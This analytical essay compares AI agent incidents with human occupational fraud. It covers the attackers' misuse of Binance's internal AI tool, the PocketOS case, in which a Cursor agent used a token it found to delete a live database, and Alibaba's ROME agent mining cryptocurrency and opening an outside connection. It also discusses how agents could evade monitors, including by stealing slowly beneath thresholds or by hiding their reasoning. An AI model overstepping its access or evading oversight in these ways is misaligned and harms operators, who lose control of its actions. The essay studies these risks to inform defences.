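The attackers kept some access for almost four hours after the transfer at 20:24, but they took at most another $1.4 billion. At the pace of the first 19 minutes, they would have taken about $59 billion more. They slowed down mainly because they had emptied the wallets they could reach. TRM Labs, quoted in ITWeb's *Binance hit by $6.3bn crypto-currency hack*, found that the five XRP wallets had only their minimum balances left. On Ethereum, the attackers returned several times to take customers' new deposits, much as Crundwell lived off Dixon's incoming taxes. Binance's suspension of withdrawals may also have slowed them by closing some routes to other wallets.

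The theft amounted to about 4.4% of Binance's reserves, according to The Block's *Binance* (2026), an analysis generally favourable to the exchange. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, but it took the smallest share of the victim's assets among exchange thefts where that share can be estimated. WazirX lost nearly half of its reserves, and Mt. Gox lost most of its bitcoin and shut down. The attackers could not reach the other 95% of Binance's reserves, however fast they moved money out of the hot wallet.

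So a somewhat faster response would not have saved much. If Binance had revoked the permission after two hours instead of four, it would have prevented some late collections of new deposits and perhaps a second wave of thefts at about 23:05, which took $38 million. A few large transfers have no published time, so the saving could be greater. But only about $0.4 billion had gone before the bitcoin left at 20:20, so an automatic control that stopped all signing at that moment would have saved more than 90% of the money. It would have had to act within the first few minutes, before a conference call could have decided anything.

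### What a freeze can recover

A halt prevents further loss, while a freeze may recover some of the money already taken. Much of the stolen money was in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of something steady such as the US dollar. A stablecoin's issuer can block anyone from moving it. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told CBS News that two issuers, Circle and Tether, froze $2.4 billion within an hour of the attack (*How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole*). Binance later put the total frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what the attackers took.

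The attackers knew that this would happen and hurried to exchange stablecoins for assets that no company can freeze. The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026) described how they gave up as much as 26% of the market value to trade quickly. In one set of trades, they turned $325 million into $285 million in nearly 20 minutes. The issuers' first freezes came minutes too late for about $786 million, which the attackers had already converted.

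Recovery also depends heavily on what the thieves took. When attackers robbed the exchange Bitget of $388 million in September 2026, issuers could freeze only about $318,000, less than 0.1%, because most of the money was in XRP and ether. Mercado Bitcoin, Brazil's largest exchange, lost an estimated $49 million, of which about $10 million was frozen, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. An organisation can use the same distinction when deciding what an agent can access, because a payment that a bank can recall carries less risk than an irreversible one of the same size.

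US authorities obtained court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion, according to CBS News' *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance*, but a judge would normally still have to decide who has a legitimate claim to the money before it could be returned. Binance first got back $27.8 million, or 0.4% of its loss, Jeong reported in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*. By contrast, Dixon eventually recovered 74% of its loss, mostly from its auditors and its bank.

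### The victim's own AI tool

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued that the attackers' use of Binance's AI tool was the only new part of the theft. UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* relayed his argument from The Jerusalem Post that everything else was familiar, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission to install software. None of these required a language model. The attackers used the victim's own AI, whereas security experts usually worry about AI that attackers bring themselves.

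Segal is right about where to look, but the tool's importance is hard to judge because Binance has not disclosed which of the tool's functions the attackers misused, or whether it was an agent in the full sense. It helped them get from one employee's computer to two others, so its effect was on A. It apparently didn't affect the speed of the theft, which came from a script and a signing system that approved whatever the script requested. The attackers had already broken into two computers by ordinary deception, and with more time they might have reached the others that way too. This was a hijacking, in the terms used earlier for the causes of loss, so it gives no evidence about what an AI model would do with the same access if left to itself.

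Segal also pointed out that an engineer who suspects a job interview was a trap may hesitate to report it, because that means admitting to looking for another job on a work computer. Segal wants companies to promise in advance that they won't punish people for such reports. The Binance engineer was the person best placed to give a tip and had this motive not to, though nothing published about the case establishes that the engineer kept quiet because of it.

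### Fast losses and patient agents

One objection is that fast losses are easy to notice. Knight's senior staff saw the positions build up at the open, and outsiders could watch the money leave Binance on public ledgers almost as it happened. The median occupational fraud, by contrast, runs for a year before anyone detects it. If an agent's speed makes its harm obvious, organisations may have less to fear from a fast agent than from a bookkeeper who steals slowly.

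The reply is sound about detection, and it makes a good case for automatic limits, which can act on an obvious signal without waiting for a person. It is weaker when people have to stop the losses. Knight's staff noticed the problem at once, but the firm still lost $460 million, and Binance's alert came four minutes before the largest transfer. Global Ledger, a company that traces stolen cryptocurrency, found that in about 76% of 255 hacks in 2025, the thieves moved the funds before anyone publicly reported the incident.

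The reply also assumes that an agent will work as fast as it can. An agent that wanted to take as much as possible, and knew how its employer watched for theft, might choose to go slowly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company blocks an account once $50,000 has left it in a day. An agent that sends $10,000 every second takes $50,000 before the block, while one that takes $40,000 a day never triggers it and has taken $10 million after 250 working days. A second limit of $1 million a quarter would stop the slower agent after 25 days, but the agent could respond by taking less each day. The company would then have to rely on the checks that would have caught Crundwell, such as comparing payments with records that the payer does not control.

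This possibility matters less for accidents, most of which a good automatic limit should catch early. To go slowly on purpose, an AI agent would have to keep the same aim for weeks and have some understanding of how the monitoring works. Neither the Knight case nor the Binance case involved an AI model doing this.

The people who robbed Binance adjusted their pace. They prepared for months, when haste could have exposed them, then emptied the wallets in minutes because the first large transfer was bound to raise the alarm. Afterwards they quickly moved the funds that issuers could freeze and left much of the bitcoin where it was. Global Ledger reports that hackers generally move quickly at first and become more cautious once a theft is public. Someone who hijacked a company's agent could likewise keep it at its normal work until enough money was within its reach.

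## The PocketOS deletion: wide access without years of service

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, in nine seconds. The agent was working on a routine task, and nobody at PocketOS had realised it could reach the database. By contrast, Crundwell worked for Dixon for 13 years before she controlled its accounts, and the Binance attackers spent months getting into the system that signed withdrawals.

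In the ACFE's survey, typical losses rise with the fraudster's years of service. The PocketOS case helps show how much of that pattern depends on length of service itself.

### What tenure stands for

The ACFE asked examiners for the main perpetrator's tenure, meaning how long that person had worked for the organisation at the time of the fraud.

| Tenure | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
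| Less than 1 year | 10% | $50,000 |
| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 |
| More than 10 years | 21% | $200,000 |

The median loss quadruples from the shortest tenure to the longest, a smaller difference than the 9.5-fold gap between employees and executives or the 28-fold gap between frauds that ended within six months and those that ran for more than five years. The bands differ in width, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that tenure matters mainly because of what comes with it.

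Long-serving staff tend to have more authority, so they can steal more. They know which accounts nobody reconciles and which manager signs without reading. Checks on them may also relax, as they did in Dixon, so a fraud can run longer. Some of the pattern may also exist because someone in their first year has not had time to run a five-year scheme.

These are correlations, and tenure may have little effect of its own. In an invented example, every fraud by a junior employee costs $50,000 and every fraud by an executive costs $475,000, regardless of tenure. If all the first-year fraudsters are junior, their average is $50,000. If 35% of the fraudsters with more than ten years' service are executives, that group's average is about $199,000, roughly four times as much, even though only rank affects the losses. The survey reports medians, so this example does not reconstruct its figures, but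 it shows how rank alone could produce a similar pattern.

In 55% of the cases, the people involved had five years' service or less, so an employer who watches only the veterans will miss most frauds. Newer staff aren't necessarily more likely to steal, because the survey did not count honest employees and newer staff may also make up 55% of the workforce.

An AI agent can quickly gain much of the access and trust that an employee builds up over years. Its access depends on the credentials it holds or can find, and it can search a company's files for them in minutes. Its supervisors may relax their checks after a few weeks of good results. It also may not need a long scheme to do serious damage, because a single command can destroy years of a company's work.

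### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the most detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers can test changes without affecting customers.

There the agent hit a credential mismatch, meaning a login or key was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but the token also allowed every other operation in the company's Railway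 account, including deleting the live database that customers depended on.

The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to send Railway commands. Railway carried out the request at once, without asking for confirmation. This deleted the volume that held the live database, along with the backups that PocketOS could see.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment processor kept charging newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the restored database.

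### When it happened and what was lost

News reports disagree about the date and the damage, but the two companies' own statements resolve most of the disagreement. Crane posted his account on Saturday 25 April and wrote that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, which was Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database gives the same date. In an ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) calls Sunday the day after the incident, apparently counting from Crane's post.

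Three months of PocketOS's records were missing for about two days before Railway recovered them. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again with all its data, and Crane publicly confirmed the recovery. Early coverage, such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), described months of data as wiped out. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* also lists significant data loss.

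PocketOS's full recovery took about two days, most of which was spent getting the problem to someone who could fix it. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and another Railway manager within ten minutes of the deletion. According to Leib, Crane and Cooper both said that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact on Sunday. The often-repeated figure of a 30-hour outage is misleading, because 30 hours is roughly how long PocketOS had been waiting when Crane wrote his post. By then its customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps, and the full recovery was still about a day away.

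The companies also disagree about the backups. Crane relied on Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab said that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre fire. Crane evidently could not see those copies or restore from them himself.

Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already restrict tokens to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Those restrictions limit where a token works but not which operations it allows, so even a narrower token for managing the live service's web addresses might have been able to delete its database.

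PocketOS was also lucky that the agent's command deleted a whole volume. Another Railway customer, who had erased data from inside a database, asked for the same rescue in a support forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The customer was told that this was a very different situation, because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume.

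### An error that shows how far access extended

The deletion was an error, and it resembled fraud only in the access the agent had. The agent gained nothing and did not hide what it had done. When Crane asked for an explanation, it said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its instructions.

This reply, which Crane called a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong. The model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question, and a plausible explanation may not match the process that led to the deletion. The instruction it quoted also prohibited destructive commands in git, a system for tracking changes to code, and the deletion was not a git command. Crane sensibly concluded that written instructions are only advice to a model, so the token and the API have to enforce the limits.

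The agent's actions are better evidence. It recklessly used a token it happened to find, and it apparently mistook a live volume for a test one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* counts neither as misalignment, a word it reserves for a model pursuing a goal of its own. Using the token would count under the broader definition given earlier.

The case is good evidence of how far an agent's access can extend, though it is no evidence of how an agent would behave if it wanted to steal. PocketOS meant to give the agent access only to the staging environment, but the agent could obtain access to the whole Railway account. An employer estimating A therefore has to count every key that the agent could find, including the ones people have forgotten.

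A contractor using the same computer would have had the same access on their first morning, but would probably not have looked through unrelated files for a key, and might well have asked about one before using it to delete something. New staff are safer than their access suggests partly because they don't know where the keys are and hesitate to use the ones they find, but neither limit stopped the agent.

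A delay before the deletion took effect would have helped, but faster detection would not have, because the damage was complete before anyone could react. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to cancel, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so with the same delay he would have had nearly 48 hours to cancel the deletion. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

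### How users widen an agent's permissions

PocketOS never decided to trust its agent with the live database, but people sometimes give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models, some from its coding agent, Claude Code, and the rest from the API that other businesses use to build their own agents.

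At the time, Claude Code needed the user's approval for each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without asking, in about 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. That can work well when an agent goes wrong slowly, but nobody could have interrupted the PocketOS deletion in time.

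The agent's longest turns also got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% rose from about 25 minutes to 45. The increase was smooth across model releases. If people had been responding only to better models, it should have jumped with each release. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, harder tasks and product improvements all contributed.

The study only moderately supports the idea that agents earn this freedom. People who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the tool, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Others may have finally changed a setting that annoyed them. The approval data also come from a single product that people use mostly for software work.

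Even if the whole increase reflects trust, it follows the user's experience rather than the agent's length of service. An employer's experience with an accountant grows with the accountant's tenure, but a user with 750 sessions behind them can switch to a model released yesterday and keep the same settings.

Later figures suggest that users gave many approvals with little review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not in itself a failure, but Anthropic suspects that many people were clicking without reading. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that automatically approved certain commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission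 checks switched off.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. In auto mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic argues that this is safer than relying on people who approve almost everything, though it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. By default, a first-time user now gives the tool a degree of independence that many earlier users granted only after hundreds of sessions, if at all.

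Approval settings determine whether an agent has to ask before it acts, while its credentials determine how much damage it can do if it doesn't ask. The evidence of growing trust is about approvals. PocketOS's token allowed everything from the day the company created it, regardless of the agent's past work.

### A model's record as a reference

A model already in wide use has a far longer record than an accountant with a CV and perhaps two references, because copies of it have worked for very many other people. For one study of how people use Claude Code, for example, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

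A record of that size can be strong evidence. If an event has not happened in N independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ N. If someone had checked 400,000 sessions for destructive deletions and found none, the true rate would probably be below one in 133,000 sessions. An accountant with ten spotless years has worked about 2,500 days, so by the same rule we could say only that their rate of disastrous days is probably below one in 830. Anthropic's study did not count deletions, so the 400,000-session example is hypothetical.

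Human references also have a weakness that a model's record may avoid. In the ACFE's survey, 88% of fraudsters had never faced a fraud charge and 85% had no known history of discipline for fraud. Background checks would have picked out few of these culprits, though the figures don't make the checks useless, since most honest people have clean records too. People can also turn to theft after years of honest service, as Crundwell apparently did. A person may run into debt or come to resent an employer, but a model with fixed weights does not change in these ways between jobs.

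An agent's track record depends on more than its model. Anthropic describes an agent's autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and therefore doubts that tests before deployment can fully predict it. At PocketOS, Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor supplied the product around it, PocketOS added its own project rules, and Railway provided the API and the token. Good results with one combination are weaker evidence about another, and a new prompt or tool can change how the agent behaves.

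Models are also replaced quickly. By August 2026, less than four months after the deletion, Anthropic had at least two newer Opus models, 4.7 and 5. A new version may behave like its predecessor in many ways, but it has different weights. A company that always uses the latest model may never use the same one for a full year.

The record also covers some kinds of work better than others. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its API, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. A company that wants an agent to pay its suppliers therefore has much less evidence to rely on than one that wants it to write code. Even Anthropic's own record of agents that other businesses build is incomplete, because it can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same piece of work, or whether a trade that Claude orders goes through.

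Much of the recorded work was also supervised. In the API sample of nearly a million actions, which Anthropic classified using Claude, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Supervisors may be a large part of the reason for a good record, so an employer who removes them can't assume the results will continue. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions.

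A large record is also less reassuring when a company uses agents heavily. At a rate of one disaster per 133,000 sessions, a company running 1,000 sessions a day would expect one about every four and a half months.

Anthropic had warned that the model in this case, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to take initiative that users did not intend. The warning appeared in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's behaviour and safety.

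It makes sense for employers to treat a model's record like a reference from a different kind of job. They can give the agent narrow access at first, widen it as results accumulate in their own systems, and narrow it again when the model, prompt or tools change. Tests in simulated offices can provide some evidence before those results exist. But PocketOS could not have learned from the model's record, however good, that a token for managing web addresses could delete its database.

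## Alibaba's ROME agent: diverted resources with no lifestyle and no confidants

Crane knew about the PocketOS deletion within minutes because the database was gone. An agent that quietly uses its employer's resources for something else could escape notice for much longer. When people do this, employers mostly rely on other people to notice and report it. In 2025, researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba found that a coding agent had diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining without being told to. The agent had no colleagues to confide in and could not live beyond its means. The mining came to light through a firewall alert.

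### How human frauds come to light

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 24% of all the frauds, far more than internal audit did.

| Method of detection | Share of cases | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
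| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |

Monitoring and surveillance found frauds in about half the time that tips took. But the methods may catch different frauds, so an employer that replaced tips with monitoring wouldn't necessarily halve the length of its frauds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring catches half of all frauds in their seventh month and tips catch the rest in their seventeenth. Without tips, the frauds that monitoring missed would continue past their seventeenth month.

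Organisations with a formal way to report fraud had a median loss of $100,000 and a median duration of 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Some of the difference may come from other precautions, since an employer that sets up a hotline probably takes fraud more seriously.

### Red flags in hindsight

The ACFE also gave examiners a list of 20 behavioural red flags and asked which ones the fraudster had shown. At least one appeared in 84% of cases. The most common were living beyond one's means, at 39%, and financial difficulties, at 29%.

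These figures don't show how well the flags would work as a warning system, because the examiners recorded them after they knew who the fraudster was, and the survey has no matching figure for honest staff. With 20 traits on the list, the share of honest staff who show at least one could be high. If each trait appeared independently in 5% of honest employees, 64% of them would show at least one. At 9% per trait, 85% would, about the same as the fraudsters. Both rates are invented, and real traits tend to occur together, which would lower the totals. Hindsight may also inflate the fraudsters' figure, because an investigator who knows that someone stole may remember ordinary shyness as defensiveness.

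Fraudsters with at least one flag caused a median loss of $125,000, compared with $94,000 for those with none. Flags may be more common among people who commit larger frauds, or examiners may have looked harder at those people.

An employer who replaces a bookkeeper with an agent therefore loses less than the 84% suggests. In Dixon, Crundwell's visible wealth didn't lead anyone to the theft. Losing tips is more serious, because tips did expose the frauds that the ACFE counted.

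### The alerts from the training servers

ROME is an open-source model with 30 billion weights that plans and carries out multi-step coding tasks, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The agent worked in sandboxes, enclosed computing environments meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems.

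Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The firewall also detected attempts to reach other parts of the internal network.

The researchers first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured network rule or an intruder. This was reasonable because criminals often mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

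The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The researchers saw in the model's logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. No task included instructions to mine or make outside connections, and the agent didn't need to do either to finish its work.

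The researchers were most struck by an instance in which the agent opened and used a connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer. Such a connection can let someone outside get past a firewall that checks only incoming traffic. The researchers also found that processors meant for training had been mining cryptocurrency instead.

The researchers responded by reviewing the logs for the whole dataset and sorting the problems into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of human-set limits, and untrustworthy behaviour such as hiding side aims or altering logs. They then built practice tasks with hazards hidden in otherwise normal work. In one, the agent could finish a coding task more easily by changing a protected system file. They also produced example solutions that completed such tasks safely, for use in later training.

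In their own account of the incident, the researchers described only the new training material and gave no rates of unsafe behaviour before and after it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that they also put tighter restrictions on the model.

### What the researchers left out

The researchers did not publish how much computing power the agent diverted, how long each episode lasted, how many runs it affected or how much cryptocurrency it earned. They also didn't identify the outside computer or explain what the agent used the connection for. ROME provides no value for A, v or T in the loss formula.

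Possible losses vary widely with the number of processors diverted. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, diverting one processor for a month would cost $1,460, less than the $1,900 a month that the ACFE found for false expense claims. Diverting a thousand would cost $1.46 million a month, 70 times the median monthly loss from fraud by executives.

It is also unclear which model was responsible. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* noticed that the researchers described the incident in their section on preparing training data. At that stage, other models did the tasks, and ROME later learned from their recorded attempts. But the researchers also wrote that the behaviour arose during reinforcement learning, which suggests that ROME itself was responsible. Most news coverage followed that reading.

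The agent's motive is harder still to establish. The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. The researchers published none of the agent's reasoning. They called the behaviour "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use", which could mean that the agent sought resources to help with its tasks or that the behaviour was an accidental by-product.

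Readers have suggested several other explanations. The LessWrong discussion quotes a follow-up statement, attributed to Alibaba, about a model assigned to investigate abnormal processor use on a server. According to the statement, the model went beyond its task and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create something suspicious to investigate. If so, the agent wasn't trying to earn anything. But that explanation is hard to reconcile with the original account, in which the mining diverted real computing power and the violations recurred in several runs.

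A commenter on *sfv's shortform* suspected that the agent had installed a malicious software package. The commenter argued that the outside connection would have been almost useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba's cloud, but very useful to an attacker trying to get in. Participants in a prediction market on the incident also considered whether an employee had been mining on the company's servers.

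Each explanation implies a different cause of loss, and a different record would help to confirm it:

| Explanation | Type of cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted money or computing power for its task | Reckless pursuit of a task | Reasoning written before the first mining step |
| The agent staged an attack for a security exercise | Reckless pursuit of a task, or error | The wording of the task and the agent's plan |
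| The agent installed tampered software | Hijacking | The package itself, and a connection that began after its installation |
| An employee used the servers | Occupational fraud | Login records and the owner of the account that received the coins |

The alerts matched the agent's episodes, so it is unlikely that an employee acted separately. The match doesn't tell us which of the other three explanations is right, because the agent's actions would also lead to the traffic if it had unknowingly installed a tampered package. The published evidence supports the claim that code run by an agent mined cryptocurrency without anyone asking for it, but not a confident claim about why.

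### Signals that an agent does not give

Living beyond one's means is a useful sign of fraud only when thieves spend money near people who know roughly what they earn. An agent buys nothing for itself. An outsider who has hijacked the agent may well spend the proceeds on a house, but the company running the agent has never met that person and won't see the spending. The company can still use payment and network records to check where the money or computing power went.

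Financial difficulties and trouble at work can appear before a theft, so they may give an employer some warning. In the survey, 45% of fraudsters had experienced a work problem such as a poor performance review, a refused pay rise or fear of losing their job. An agent has no personal finances or career. The closest things it has to a motive are its instructions and the rewards used in its training. An employer can at least read the instructions, but the researchers found nothing about mining in ROME's.

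Divorce or family problems appeared in 9% of cases. Relatives also see things that an employer can't, such as unexplained deposits or a second phone, and an angry spouse may report them. An AI agent has no family to notice or report such signs.

Refusing to take holidays was among the red flags associated with the longest frauds, which lasted a median of at least 18 months. This is probably because a fraudster who never goes away never has a stand-in, like Kathe Swanson, who might notice the fraud. An agent doesn't take leave, so its constant presence at work isn't a warning sign. But its employer can get much the same benefit as a holiday would provide by occasionally giving its work to a person or a different model and having them start from independent records. Another copy of the same model would be a weaker check because it might make the same choices.

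Two or more people took part in 49% of the survey's fraud cases, and any of them could boast, quarrel with the others or confess. A single AI agent can do the same work without accomplices. Copies of a model might in principle report one another, unless they all misbehave together.

Some signals of human fraud don't depend on the fraudster having a private life. An unusually close association with a vendor or customer appeared in 17% of cases, and an agent that steers orders to one supplier would leave a similar pattern in the purchasing records. People outside the organisation would also still report problems, since a supplier whose payment goes missing would complain whether a clerk or an agent was meant to send it. Outsiders gave 34% of the tips, and their tips exposed about 15% of all the frauds.

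ROME's mining had no outside victim of this kind, because the computing power belonged to the organisation training the agent, so diverted computing is a harder case than diverted payments. For AI agents in general, nobody can say how much of the 43% would disappear, because the ACFE doesn't separate tips about a colleague's private life from tips about a strange invoice.

### What the logs can replace

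But an employer can have a far better record of an agent's work than of a person's, because software can store each command the agent sends and each reply it receives. The FBI had to reconstruct Crundwell's thefts from years of bank records, while ROME's developers could match an alert to a particular episode and read what the agent had done in it.

The log has to be stored where the agent can't change it. Among human fraudsters, 17% deleted or withheld electronic files to hide what they had done, and an agent with the right permissions could do the same in a moment. The log also has to cover the programs the agent starts. If an agent installs a package that then contacts other computers, the agent's own log may contain only the installation command. At Alibaba, the firewall recorded the network connections, and the researchers needed both the firewall's records and the agent's log.

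Someone also has to read the logs. ROME's logs already contained the evidence, but the researchers checked them only after the firewall alerts. They had trained ROME on more than a million recorded task attempts. At one record a minute, eight hours a day, a person would need more than eight working years to read a million, so another program has to do most of the reading.

That program will raise many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million episodes involve misconduct, and that an automated monitor catches 95 of them but also flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would produce about 1,095 alerts, of which 9% would be real, hardly better than the 7% in the earlier invented example of employees who lived beyond their pay. But these alerts are easier to check than the finances of hundreds of honest employees, because a reviewer could read all 1,095 records in a little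 over two days without accusing anyone.

### Whether written reasoning reveals misconduct

Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and their operators can keep this text. Employers have no similar record of a person's thinking. An agent that planned a theft in its written reasoning would reveal the plan before it took any money, so this text could partly substitute for a confidant.

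Monitoring a model's reasoning worked well in one setting. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied an OpenAI model that cheated on coding tasks by making the tests pass without doing the work. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, but 60% when it could see only the actions.

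A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints to the answers into test questions and looked for cases where a model had used the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

The difficulty of the task may explain much of the difference. A model can use a hint without writing about it, but a long task is harder to do without notes. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When a task was hard enough that the models had to write out their reasoning, they could hide their aims from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. All three studies used models now well out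 of date, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

Mining cryptocurrency takes several steps, so an agent that set out to do it would probably leave some trace of the plan if it wrote down its reasoning. But developers have reasons to keep that reasoning short, including the cost of producing it, and shorter reasoning leaves investigators with less to read. ROME's team removed long, repetitive reasoning from its training examples because it made the agent less efficient, and treated reasoning as an optional part of the recorded attempts.

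When Baker and colleagues penalised their model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Similarly, a human thief who learns that a colleague has been reporting their conversations will stop talking to that colleague. ROME's developers trained it on examples of safe behaviour instead of punishing revealing thoughts. This may be less likely to teach the model to hide its intentions, but they published no test of it.

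### Putting the agent back in the same situation

Investigators can closely recreate the conditions in which an agent diverted resources and see whether it does so again, which they can't do with a bookkeeper who stole. They can load the same weights, restore the same files and instructions, and run the task as many times as they like, changing one thing at a time. If the mining stopped when they blocked a suspect software package, the hijacking explanation would become much more likely. If it continued, they could change the wording of the task.

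The method requires the developers to have saved a version of the model from close to the time of the incident, because a model's weights change throughout training. Websites and software packages that the agent used may also have changed since then. Because a model's output is partly random, rare behaviour takes many attempts to reproduce. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000 runs, investigators would need about 3,000 runs.

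ROME's developers were well placed to rerun the mining episodes because they had packaged each training task with a fixed computing environment and a set of tests to make it reproducible. They reported no reruns, though a few thousand might have settled most of the argument about the agent's motives.

### When records are enough

After an alarm, logs, written reasoning and reruns can replace much of what an investigator would learn from informants. They are less reliable for raising the alarm, which is what most tips do. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents.

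Tips can expose fraud that nobody had decided in advance to look for, which is hard to replicate in software. Swanson wasn't looking for a secret account when she found one. Alibaba's firewall detected signs of mining, a familiar crime. If the agent had spent the same computing power on something that resembled normal training, the firewall probably wouldn't have flagged it. A model that reads logs for anything odd comes closer to an observant colleague, but if it shares the agent's weights, it may have the same blind spots.

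An employer can partly close this gap by comparing the resources it put in with the results. Dixon's auditors could have checked whether the sewers the city paid for had been built. ROME's developers knew how many processor-hours they had reserved and could estimate how much training those hours should have produced, so a large shortfall would have stood out whatever the agent had done with the time. In the survey, account reconciliation took a median of eight months to expose a fraud, but a company could compare computing records every hour. This check would still miss small diversions. If the output of normal training varies by 5% from one run to the next, a 2% loss will look like part of that variation.

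## Simulated office experiments: testing an agent before trusting it

An employer can check someone's past before trusting them with money, but most of the fraudsters in the ACFE's survey had clean records. Only 4% had a prior fraud conviction. About 14% had been disciplined for fraud, but more than half of those had been disciplined only by the organisation they went on to defraud, so a former employer could have given a warning in a reference for only roughly 6%.

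*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which compares human and AI insiders, notes that many personnel security practices have little empirical evidence behind them. One difficulty is that an employer can't test a candidate by leaving them alone with an open safe a thousand times and counting the thefts. A developer can come close to this with an AI model by running it many times in a simulated office where it has a reason and an opportunity to misbehave.

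### The 2025 experiments

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from all the major developers. Each model acted as an agent that could read a fictional company's email and send messages without approval.

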